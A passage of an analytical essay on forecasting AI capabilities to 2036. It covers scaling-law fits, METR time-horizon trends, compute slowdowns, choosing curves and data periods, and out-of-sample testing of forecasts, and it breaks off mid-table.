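$N$ is the number of parameters, or adjustable numbers, in the model, and $D$ is the number of tokens, or text fragments, in its training data. $E$ is the lowest loss any model could reach, since no model can predict text perfectly. Training takes about $C = 6ND$ operations. If a laboratory divides its compute optimally between $N$ and $D$, the loss above $E$ shrinks in proportion to $C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$. The fit implied that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher,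 which was four times as large but had used about the same compute.

The numbers in the formula were less secure than the general finding. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered many of the data points from a published chart for *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024), and found that Hoffmann's fitted formula did not match them well. The published confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs, when Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500. The refit changed every parameter:

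| Fit | $E$ | $A$ | $B$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406 | 411 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482 | 2,085 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

Within the range of the experiments, the choice between these formulas makes little difference. Over ten years of compute growth, from $10^{27}$ to $10^{34}$ operations, it matters a good deal:

| Formula | Loss at $10^{27}$ | Loss at $10^{34}$ | Reduction |
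|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan, no floor | – | – | 55% |
| Hoffmann | 1.77 | 1.70 | 4% |
| Refit | 1.86 | 1.82 | 2% |

The two estimates of the floor differ by 0.13, more than the whole ten-year improvement under either formula. Hoffmann's systematic comparisons covered training budgets from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $3 \times 10^{21}$ operations, and training Chinchilla took about $6 \times 10^{23}$. A run of $10^{27}$ is more than 300,000 times larger than the top of the systematic range, and the forecast extends another factor of ten million beyond that.

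The data would also run out. At $10^{34}$ operations, the refit requires about $1.3 \times 10^{17}$ tokens, and Hoffmann's version requires nine times as many. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024) that the usable stock of public human-written text is about $3 \times 10^{14}$ tokens. Laboratories would have to generate hundreds of times that much text or use the compute in other ways.

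In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success, so the loss on ordinary text is no longer a good measure of what the compute achieved. Devvrit Khatri and colleagues studied this kind of training in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), using more than 400,000 chip-hours. The success rate followed an S-shaped curve as compute increased, and they correctly predicted the course of a 100,000 chip-hour run from its early part. Different training methods levelled off at different ceilings, so a ten-year forecast would have to assume a ceiling for methods not yet invented.

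### From loss to benchmark scores

Small changes in loss can accompany large changes in what a model can do. Under the refit formula, increasing compute from the level of GPT-3 in 2020 (about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations) to $10^{27}$ lowers the loss by only 0.13. The remaining 0.04 above the floor could matter more than the 0.13 drop or much less, and we can't tell which from the formula.

Analysts usually predict a model's capability in two steps, first estimating its loss on a particular task and then using that loss to predict its score. This can work well for short extrapolations. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Akshita Bhagia and colleagues trained a set of small models with 1% of the compute used for two larger ones, and used them to predict the larger models' accuracy on four multiple-choice tests to within two percentage points.

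Performance on those four tests is unusually predictable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho, 2025) collected published results and found that performance scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment, such as using a different set of text to measure the loss, could change the pattern completely.

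Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found one reason for this in multiple-choice tests. Loss depends on the probability a model gives to the correct answer, but the model's score also depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong ones. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.20 to 0.30 and the probability of one wrong answer from 0.15 to 0.35. The loss falls, but the model now gets the question wrong.

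Capability scores averaged over many tests predict METR's time horizon better than a typical single benchmark does. Ho and colleagues converted their scores into time horizons by fitting a line to about 60% of the models that had both, then checking it on the rest. The scores predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85. For the 18 single benchmarks with enough data, the median R² was 0.62, and some did worse than guessing the average. One reached 0.97, but it shared only about ten models with METR's data.

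Even the combined score gives a wide range when extrapolated. The three-year projection by Ho and colleagues corresponds to a time horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

### If compute growth slows

Suppose capital spending grows by 77% a year for three more years, to about $4 trillion, and then by 5% a year. If each dollar still buys 40% more computing every year, companies will buy about 225 times as much compute in 2036 as in 2026. That is 7.8 doublings, compared with 20 to 23 if training compute continued to grow four- or fivefold a year.

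In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker modeled how slower compute growth would affect METR's time-horizon trend. In their model, researchers need compute to find better algorithms, so slower compute growth also slows algorithmic progress. Because compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they derived that the growth of one must be proportional to the growth of the other. When they applied this to OpenAI's projection of its compute, they found one case in which AI would reach an 80% success rate on month-long tasks seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests.

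The same rule applies to the 2036 forecast. Each doubling of compute has come with about 0.74 doublings of the time horizon, so 7.8 doublings of compute would bring about 5.8 doublings of the time horizon. If the time horizon grows at the old rate until December 2026 and at the slower rate afterwards, it reaches about 1,800 hours in 2036, compared with 5 million hours on the straight line. An analyst who is certain that it will pass 2,000 hours by then is therefore assuming either that spending will keep growing very fast beyond 2029 or that something other than compute will drive the growth.

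Better algorithms are the obvious candidate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and others, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, ten years of algorithmic progress would be equivalent to 15 doublings of compute. The later work on capability scores gives higher estimates, though Ho and colleagues call them broadly consistent with the earlier one.

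But these gains were already part of the past trend, so an analyst can't count them again as a replacement for compute. To make up for the 12 to 15 doublings of compute missing in the slowdown above, algorithmic progress would have to run at nearly twice its past speed.

Algorithmic progress may also not continue at even its old speed if compute grows slowly. Earlier estimates put the total gain from algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace that gain to individual improvements. Their small-scale experiments accounted for less than a factor of 10, and innovations described in other studies accounted for less than another factor of 10. Most of the rest came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of compute. Including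 this effect, they could explain a gain of nearly 7,000-fold. Gains of this kind would shrink or arrive later if training runs stopped getting larger.

AI might speed up AI research. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study, published in November 2026, which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If that is right, and the effect lasted through a shortage of compute, it would roughly fill the gap. However, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI has automated some parts of the work. OpenAI's researchers write more code and run more experiments than before, but OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures. It adds that compute may become a more important bottleneck as others disappear.

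### From benchmark scores to useful work

A high score on a test of real programming problems does not mean that people would use the code. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), software project maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark. They objected to poor code quality and breaches of project conventions, which the benchmark's automatic tests do not detect.

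AI companies have begun to publish results from their own employees' work. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded, and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty, but a person had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks.

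In November, OpenAI published a second set of measurements in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The Rundown AI reports in *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) that agents finished 46% of the research tasks delegated to them that would take a person two to four hours. Results varied greatly with the type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

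*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from OpenAI and Google with extrapolations from benchmarks. Naam converted models' ECI scores into METR time horizons at 80% success. For the same models, the converted horizons were 33 times longer than the tasks OpenAI's agents handled at that success rate, and 41 times longer than those Google's agents handled. The best model available on 1 September 2026 had a converted horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives an adjusted figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI.

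These gaps look smaller at a 50% success rate. If agents finish 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, their 50% time horizon at OpenAI is probably two or three hours. According to Faisal, the latest models have a horizon of about a working week on METR's tasks, which is roughly 16 times as long.

Failures unrelated to task length could explain part of the difference. If 15% of tasks fail because the instructions are unclear or a system is down, the agent has to succeed at 94% of the remaining tasks to reach 80% overall. On a success curve as steep as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, this alone would cut the 80% time horizon to about a quarter of its previous length. The objections Naam answers in his post include impossible tasks, the suitability of the ECI, and the possibility that Anthropic is well ahead of the other two companies.

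For a ten-year forecast, whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. A constant 33-fold gap, like the earlier one between software and visual tasks, would delay useful work by only about three years. The writer Benjamin Todd points to evidence for a constant gap in METR's first study, where AI did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. Naam finds a growing gap at OpenAI, where the length of real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. Faisal reports that the gap roughly tripled over that period.

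A few months of data from one company can't settle this. OpenAI's September figures also show researchers giving agents longer, higher-level tasks as the agents improve. If the new tasks are harder than old ones of the same length, success rates will rise more slowly than ability. Researchers choose what to delegate, so the data may also leave out tasks they expect agents to fail.

METR's November update has more direct evidence on work that requires judgement. Models had to design AI evaluations that METR could use in its research, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There was some progress on the design task. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier was rated "clearly below the bar". But the update contains few such tasks, and two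 ratings are too few to estimate a growth rate. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that this kind of work is "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

Judgement will probably improve more slowly, because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, since it may take months to find out whether the choice was right. The 2036 forecast covers only self-contained technical tasks, so it could come true even if AI still chose research projects badly. Reading it as a forecast of automated research means assuming that AI able to do these tasks could also automate research, and there is very little data on that.

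### How errors in the links combine

Let $g$ be the growth of compute in doublings a year, $k$ the number of doublings of the time horizon that each one brings, and $a$ the growth from everything else, mainly algorithms. The time horizon then grows by $y = kg + a$ doublings a year. For small errors,

$$\delta y \approx k\,\delta g + g\,\delta k + \delta a$$

Suppose the analyst expects compute to grow by 1.5 doublings a year, give or take 0.5. Suppose also that $k$ is 0.5, give or take 0.15, and that $a$ is 0.56, give or take 0.35. The three terms have typical sizes of 0.25, 0.23 and 0.35 doublings a year. What they add up to depends on how the errors are related:

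| Relation between the errors | Typical error after ten years |
|---|---|
| All independent | 4.9 doublings (29-fold) |
| $k$ too high whenever $a$ is too low | 2.8 doublings (7-fold) |
| Compute and algorithms disappoint together | 6.4 doublings (85-fold) |

The second row applies when the analyst estimates $k$ and $a$ from METR's past trend. As the previous section showed, that trend determines only the sum, here $2.32k + a = 1.72$, so an analyst who overestimates the contribution of compute will underestimate that of algorithms. This is why a simple trend line over time can forecast better than a detailed model of the chain, as long as the mix of inputs stays the same.

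The third row is the main concern over ten years, because disappointing results discourage investors and a shortage of compute slows work on algorithms. An analyst who takes the range for each link from a different study and combines the ranges as if they were independent will get an overall range that is too narrow.

Errors in the last link can also offset earlier ones. If training aimed at the benchmarks speeds up the trend in benchmark performance, the gap between that performance and performance on real work widens by the same amount. An analyst who measures both the benchmark trend and the change in the gap on the same models will get roughly the right estimate for useful work. Assuming a constant gap would make the estimate too high, and an extra 0.3 doublings a year in the benchmark trend would make it eight times too high by 2036.

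## Choosing the curve and the data period

An analyst who extrapolates directly from past time horizons doesn't have to estimate every link from investment to useful work, but still has to choose which curve to fit and which years to include. These choices can change a ten-year forecast to 2036 more than most measurement errors do, and past data offer little basis for making them.

### Four curves through the same data

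Jonas Moss compared curves in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis of METR's test results. A Bayesian analysis starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity and uses the data to narrow that range. Moss gave every AI model an ability score and every task a difficulty score. Difficulty depends on the logarithm of the human time plus a random part, since some tasks are much harder than others of the same length. Ability changes with the release date $t$ along one of four curves:

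- a straight line, $a + bt$, which means exponential growth in the time horizon
- a quadratic, $a + bt + ct^2$, which here means that growth speeds up
- a power law, $a + bt^k$, which speeds up if $k$ is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1
- an S-curve that levels off at a ceiling

All four fit about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely. The table shows the average estimated date for reaching two time horizons, with 95% intervals in brackets.

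| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

Each interval assumes its curve is right, so none covers the uncertainty about which curve to use. Moss adds that the intervals are too narrow in any case because the analysis treats the human task times as exact. The estimates for the power law favoured accelerating over slowing growth. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, but the estimate of that date hardly moved from the starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

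Moss scored the curves on how well they predicted individual test results left out of the fit, and the scores differed by at most about six points. This is a weak test of the trend because the same AI model's other results stay in the data and already show how capable it is.

A METR staff member replied that Moss had used only the newer version of the tests, and that some of the curves seemed likely to fit the older results badly. The staff member thought the best candidates over the whole period would probably be the straight line and a power law with slight acceleration. Moss then refitted all four curves to the combined data. The scores were even closer, within about three points, but the trend had a visible kink around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 that no single smooth curve fit well, so Moss preferred to leave out the older models.

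They also disagreed about time horizons at 80% success. Moss's model put the latest AI model's 80% time horizon at about 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but at five minutes for randomly chosen tasks, because very hard tasks lower the success rate. METR's figure was 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80% time horizons about twice as long as METR's, and suspected that Moss's model was mistaking errors in the guessed task lengths for real differences in difficulty. With the straight-line curve, switching from average to random tasks moves the forecast date for a one-month 80% time horizon from February 2029 to October 2030. This 20-month delay is long for a forecast of 2029, but over ten years it matters much less than the choice of curve.

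### How a small bend grows

Some algebra shows why curves that agree about the past can disagree so much about the future. Suppose the logarithm of the time horizon really follows $a + bt + ct^2$, but an analyst fits a straight line to $W$ years of evenly spaced data. The typical gap between the line and the true path within the data is

$$\frac{cW^2}{\sqrt{180}}$$

and the gap $H$ years after the data end is

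$$c\left(H^2 + HW + \frac{W^2}{6}\right)$$

With seven years of data, adding a bend that shifts the fitted trend by a typical 0.1 doublings, or 7%, within the data shifts a ten-year forecast by 4.9 doublings, or about 30-fold. The forecast shifts 49 times as much as the fit to the past. With only two years of data, the ratio is about 400, so the same 0.1-doubling shift within the data changes the forecast by about 40 doublings.

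METR can't measure time horizons nearly accurately enough to detect a 7% bend, since Cotra's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 alone spans a factor of 12. Data from more models would average out some of the error, but the analyst would still need a reason from outside the data to decide whether the curve bends.

### A ceiling fitted in minutes

Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. In February 2026 they fitted a sigmoid, or S-curve, to the time horizons of METR's 15 state-of-the-art models:

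$$h(t) = \frac{K}{1+e^{-r(t-t_0)}}$$

$K$ is the ceiling, $r$ is the early growth rate, and $t_0$ is the turning point, when the curve is halfway to the ceiling and starts to flatten. METR had found that a sigmoid's turning point would be in the distant future, but in this fit it was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

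That comparison depends on how the errors are measured. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the time horizon, so a prediction that is twice the measured value counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one. Ge and colleagues minimized errors in the time horizon itself. They give no unit for these errors, but the values make sense only in minutes. The table below uses invented predictions to show the difference.

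| Model | Time horizon | Prediction | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | 1 minute | 0.9 | 24 |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 8 minutes | 16 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 151 minutes | 196 | 0.02 |

When errors are measured in minutes, a 10% miss for GPT-5 counts about 200 times as much as a 30-fold miss for GPT-2, so the last few models determine almost the whole curve. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists time horizons of 92 minutes for o3, 110 for Grok 4 and 137 for GPT-5. These models came out within four months, and almost any smooth curve looks straight over so short a period. A sigmoid is nearly straight around its turning point, so the best fit put the turning point in that period.

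Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, since METR never tried to minimize errors in minutes. They also tested their curves on the same data they used to fit them. They say they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are rather than to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

Later measurements contradicted the fitted sigmoid. The curve turns in June 2025, when the leading time horizon was about 100 minutes. A sigmoid is at half its ceiling when it turns, so the ceiling must have been roughly 200 minutes. Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a time horizon of about 12 hours and a lower bound of 5.3 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Both lower bounds are well above 200 minutes. METR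 had changed its tasks in the meantime, but that is unlikely to explain the gap, because its estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 were 289 and 293 minutes under the two versions.

The paper's second model is more useful for thinking about the long run. It treats an AI model's capability as the product of its basic ability and its ability to reason at length, each following its own sigmoid. The estimated turning points were November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The model's projection stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then levelled off.

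Both projections were too low even before they diverged. A time horizon that started at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes and doubled every 212 days would have reached about three and a quarter hours by February 2026, roughly a quarter of the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. Growth didn't stop in the summer either. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

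The argument for the second model doesn't depend on those dates. Ge and colleagues prove that if several technologies multiply one another's effects and each eventually levels off, total growth slows in steps as they mature and stops after the last one. Exponential growth over decades would then require a continuing supply of new breakthroughs. A forecaster who extends the line for ten years assumes that supply will continue, but seven years of data include very few breakthroughs.

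### Why the data can't rule out a ceiling

METR rejects sigmoids because it has seen no sign of slowing. It adds that the early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. When $h$ is far below $K$, the formula above becomes

$$h(t) \approx K e^{-rt_0}\, e^{rt}$$

The data determine the product $Ke^{-rt_0}$ but not the ceiling $K$ itself. Doubling $K$ and moving the turning point $t_0$ one doubling time later leaves the early curve unchanged.

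This makes a ceiling hard to find and equally hard to rule out. A sigmoid lies below the corresponding exponential by a fraction $h/K$. If the ceiling were 400 hours, a model with a 12-hour time horizon would be 3% below the exponential, and one with a 40-hour time horizon would be 10% below. METR's measurements could not show either gap, yet a 400-hour ceiling would prevent the time horizon from ever reaching the 2036 forecast's 2,000-hour threshold.

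### Eight curves tested on later results

A better way to choose between curves is to fit each one to early data and see how well it predicts later data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves this way on four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

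The slowest-growing candidate was a single straight line. The others were separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with at most one bend, a line with slight acceleration, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola. METR's measure was already in logarithms, so the exponential meant that the doubling time kept shrinking. The hyperbola reaches infinity on a fixed date, so it might give no forecast for 2036.

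For METR's measure, Epoch AI first fitted each curve only to models released up to January 2024 and predicted the later results. It then added one more model and repeated the process. It measured errors for the next model and over the following 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and chose the six-month error in advance as its main criterion. Counting every record-setting model as a new point can make more frequent releases look like faster progress, so Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, and the main conclusions held in all of them.

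The two separate lines did best on the ECI, METR's measure and the mathematics index. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast as the other. But several accelerating curves also predicted well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

WeirdML V2 was the exception, with a single straight line predicting best. This test gives AI models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't concentrated on training for. The data also include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change. Epoch AI notes that the three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so the acceleration may not extend to other work.

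These tests are much stronger evidence than a good fit to past data, but they have two limits for the 2036 forecast. First, Epoch AI chose its candidates in 2026, when it already knew that reasoning models had appeared, whereas a forecaster in 2023 could not have fitted a separate line to them. Second, nobody can yet fit a line to whatever comes next.

The tests also cover forecasts of at most 12 months. An error of 0.1 doublings over that period is too small to affect the ranking. But the gap between a quadratic and a straight line at its current slope grows with the square of time, so a gap of 0.1 doublings after one year becomes 10 doublings after ten years, which is a factor of about a thousand.

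### How the starting year changes the growth rate

Even if we choose a straight line on a log scale, its slope depends on the data period. METR's original doubling time of 212 days covers 2019 to early 2025. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes doubling times of 196 days for 2019 to 2025 and 131 days from 2023 onwards on the newer version of the tests. METR's figure in November 2026 was about 3.6 months.

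The last column shows when each rate would bring the time horizon to 2,000 hours, starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026.

| Data | Doubling time | Doublings in ten years | Date of 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, first version | 212 days | 17.2 | May 2030 |
| 2019 to 2025, newer version | 196 days | 18.6 | January 2030 |
| From 2023, newer version | 131 days | 27.9 | September 2028 |
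| November 2026 figure | 3.6 months | 33.3 | April 2028 |

The 95% intervals don't account for the choice of data period. They run from 162 to 223 days for the longer period and from 107 to 161 days for the shorter one, so they don't overlap. Each interval describes the uncertainty about the average growth rate in one past period, while a forecaster wants to know the growth rate in a future period. Over ten years, a doubling time of 131 days instead of 196 makes the forecast about 600 times larger.

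Starting the data in 2023 instead of 2019 shortens the doubling time by a third, while the errors in human times that ErnestScribbler tested changed it by less than 10%. But the two problems can interact. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's success curves fitted worst for GPT-4-era models, which help determine the growth rate just before the acceleration.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses the faster rate because it better covers the years when researchers have been using frontier AI in their work. This choice is sensible because it is based on the paper's question rather than on how well the line fits. It may not suit a forecast for 2036, which addresses a different question.

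### Structural breaks

A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates the data. Martin Lettau and Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's *Reconciling the Return Predictability Evidence* (2008) shows how badly a break can distort a forecast. The average dividend yield on American shares fell in the early 1990s and stayed lower. An analyst who compared the yield with its old average would have thought shares extremely expensive for most of the decade and predicted poor returns, but prices kept rising.

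Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh instead compared the yield with the average for its own period:

$$r_{t+1} = \alpha + \beta\,(x_t - \mu_t) + u_{t+1}$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the next return, $x_t$ is the logarithm of the yield, $u_{t+1}$ is the part of the return that the yield doesn't predict, and $\mu_t$ is an average that changes at each break. With this correction, the yield predicted past returns more strongly and more consistently. But investors could not have profited much from it at the time. The main difficulty was estimating the size of the shift, which was harder than estimating its date because a slow-moving ratio must be observed for many years before its new average is clear.

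In AI trends, a break can change the level, the growth rate or both. If it happens at time $\tau$, the logarithm of the time horizon from then on is

$$y_t = a + bt + j + d\,(t-\tau)$$

The one-time jump $j$ adds the same amount to every later forecast, but the effect of the change in growth rate $d$ accumulates, reaching ten times its annual size after ten years.

### Old data or little data

After a break, the analyst can use a long record that mostly reflects the old growth rate or a short one that gives a noisy estimate of the new rate. Suppose growth rises from 1.7 to 3 doublings a year, the misses around the line are independent with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.5 doublings, and $m = 4$ frontier models appear each year. A slope fitted to $W$ years of data has a standard error of

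$$\sqrt{\frac{12\sigma^2}{mW^3}}$$

This is 0.31 doublings a year with two years of data and 0.05 with seven. But if the break happened two years ago, the seven-year record includes five years of growth at the old rate. Least squares gives the old rate a weight of $3f^2 - 2f^3$, where $f$ is the fraction of the record before the break. With $f = 5/7$, the weight is 80%, and the fitted slope is about 1.96 doublings a year instead of 3.

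| Data used | Typical ten-year error if the new rate lasts | Typical ten-year error if the old rate returns |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 3 doublings | 13 doublings |
| Seven years | 10 doublings | 3 doublings |

If the new rate lasts, two years of data are better than seven when growth has changed by more than about 0.4 doublings a year. One year after a break, when only four models are available, the change must be larger than about 0.9 doublings a year for the shorter record to be better. If misses accumulate over time, as in a random walk with drift, short records are even noisier than in these calculations.

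Growth rates in AI could plausibly change temporarily. Suppose laboratories raised reinforcement learning's share of training compute from 1% to 50% over two years. Reinforcement learning compute would gain 5.6 doublings on top of the growth in total compute, but its share could then double only once more. Extrapolating a line fitted to those two years would wrongly assume that the extra growth continues.

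### Recognizing a break as it happens

Six months after the break in this example, the time horizon would be only 0.65 doublings above the old line. That is barely more than an ordinary miss, so the analyst could easily attribute it to one unusually good model. Searching for the break date also makes false alarms more likely, because some date will usually appear to fit. In a standard version of the test, when the analyst picks the most convincing date, the t-statistic has to reach about 3 rather than 2 to be significant.

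In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated doubling times of about 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024, compared with 210 days historically. It concluded that progress in 2025 was probably somewhat, but not much, faster than before. Epoch AI later dated the start of the acceleration to ten months before the post.

Another break may have happened since, according to the redacted study mentioned earlier, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimates that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3 times, as summarized by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains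 most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check the analysis because of the redactions.

Even the public chart allows more than one interpretation. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew it and found that the scores also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. Over the next year, this would be hard to distinguish from a doubled growth rate with no jump. Over ten years, a doubled rate would produce as much progress as 20 years at the old pace, while dprkay's version would produce about 16 years' worth plus the jump. METR's interval corresponds to between 13 and 30 years' worth.

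### Rules for choosing

Analysts should fit the logarithm of time horizons unless they have good reason to think that errors are the same size in minutes for weak and strong models. Every other choice rests on an assumption that the data can't confirm.

| Choice | When to use it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line through all the data | Ten-year forecasts, when nobody knows what will drive growth later | Future breaks will on average be like those since 2019 |
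| Straight line since the last break | Forecasts of a year or two | The current source of growth will continue at the same rate |
| Today's level with the older growth rate | A recent source of growth is running out | The acceleration was temporary, but its gains will last |
| Accelerating curve | Separate evidence shows what causes the acceleration, such as AI speeding up research | The cause will keep getting stronger for the whole forecast |
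| Curve with a ceiling | Evidence from outside the trend gives an approximate limit | Nobody will find a way around the limit |

For the 2036 forecast, a reasonable starting point is to fit a straight line to all the data and apply its slope from the latest reliable result. The more recent growth rate probably predicts 2027 better, but using it until 2036 assumes that a pace seen for two or three years will continue for another ten. The long-run rate is not neutral either, since the record contains only one or two breaks in trend and the best-established one increased growth.

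The analyst should choose the curve and the starting date of the data before seeing the resulting forecast, then repeat the calculation with each plausible alternative. Moving the starting date by six months in either direction is a useful check. If the forecast changes a lot, it probably depends on one or two AI models in the data. The fits alone don't determine how much weight each curve should get, so the analyst has to decide.

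These alternatives affect the forecast time horizon in 2036 much more than they affect whether it reaches 2,000 hours by then. All four growth rates in the earlier table would bring the time horizon to 2,000 hours between April 2028 and May 2030, so choosing a doubling time of four months rather than seven makes little difference to the second question. The analyst should spend more effort on estimating the chance of a ceiling or a long slowdown.

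## Testing a forecast on data it has not seen

Epoch AI compared curves by how well they predicted later results, and an analyst can test a whole forecasting method the same way. Economists have tested dozens of predictors of stock returns this way, and most did worse than a simple average.

### Scoring against a simple rival

The usual score is the out-of-sample R²:

$$R^2_{\text{OS}} = 1-\frac{\sum_t (y_t-\hat y_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t-\bar y_t)^2}$$

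Here $y_t$ is the outcome, $\hat y_t$ is the model's forecast, and $\bar y_t$ is a simple rival forecast. Both forecasts may use only data from before date $t$. For stock returns, the rival is usually the average return so far. A score of 1 means perfect forecasts, 0 means the model did as well as the rival, and a negative score means it did worse. The in-sample R² of a least-squares line can't be negative, because the line always fits at least as well as a flat line through the average, but the out-of-sample score has no lower limit.

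Suppose an analyst uses an invented index of AI investment to predict how many doublings an AI measure will gain in a year. Over five years the index rises from 1 to 5, and the measure gains 0.9, 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 and 2.3 doublings. The fitted line is 0.7 plus 0.3 times the index, with an R² of 0.90. The rival simply predicts the five-year average of 1.6. The analyst then leaves both forecasts alone for three more years:

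| Year | Investment index | Actual growth | Model's forecast | Rival's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 7 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 8 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 1.6 |

The model's squared errors add up to 1.97 and the rival's to 0.65, so the out-of-sample R² is 1 − 1.97/0.65, or −2.03. If the analyst had tested the model on year 6 alone, the R² would have been +0.36, and the analyst might have concluded that the model worked.

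The score depends heavily on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose a measure doubles 1.7 times in a year, when the model predicted 2.2 doublings and a constant growth rate predicted 1.5. The model scores 0.91 against a baseline of no growth, but −5.25 against the constant growth rate. When AI is improving quickly, almost any rising line beats a forecast of no growth, so an AI forecast should have to beat a constant growth rate.

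### How predictors of stock returns did

Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, tested the best-known predictors of the equity premium, which is the return on shares minus the short-term interest rate. They forecast each year's premium with a regression on the data available up to then, starting 20 years after a predictor's record began. The benchmark forecast was the average premium up to the same date. The longest series began in 1872, and the annual data ended in 2005.

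Twelve of the predictors were not significant even in-sample. The table lists the five models that were significant in-sample, with their adjusted R², which penalizes each coefficient in the model.

| Predictor | In-sample R² | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' book value relative to market value | 3.20% | −1.72% |
| Business investment relative to capital | 6.63% | −1.77% |
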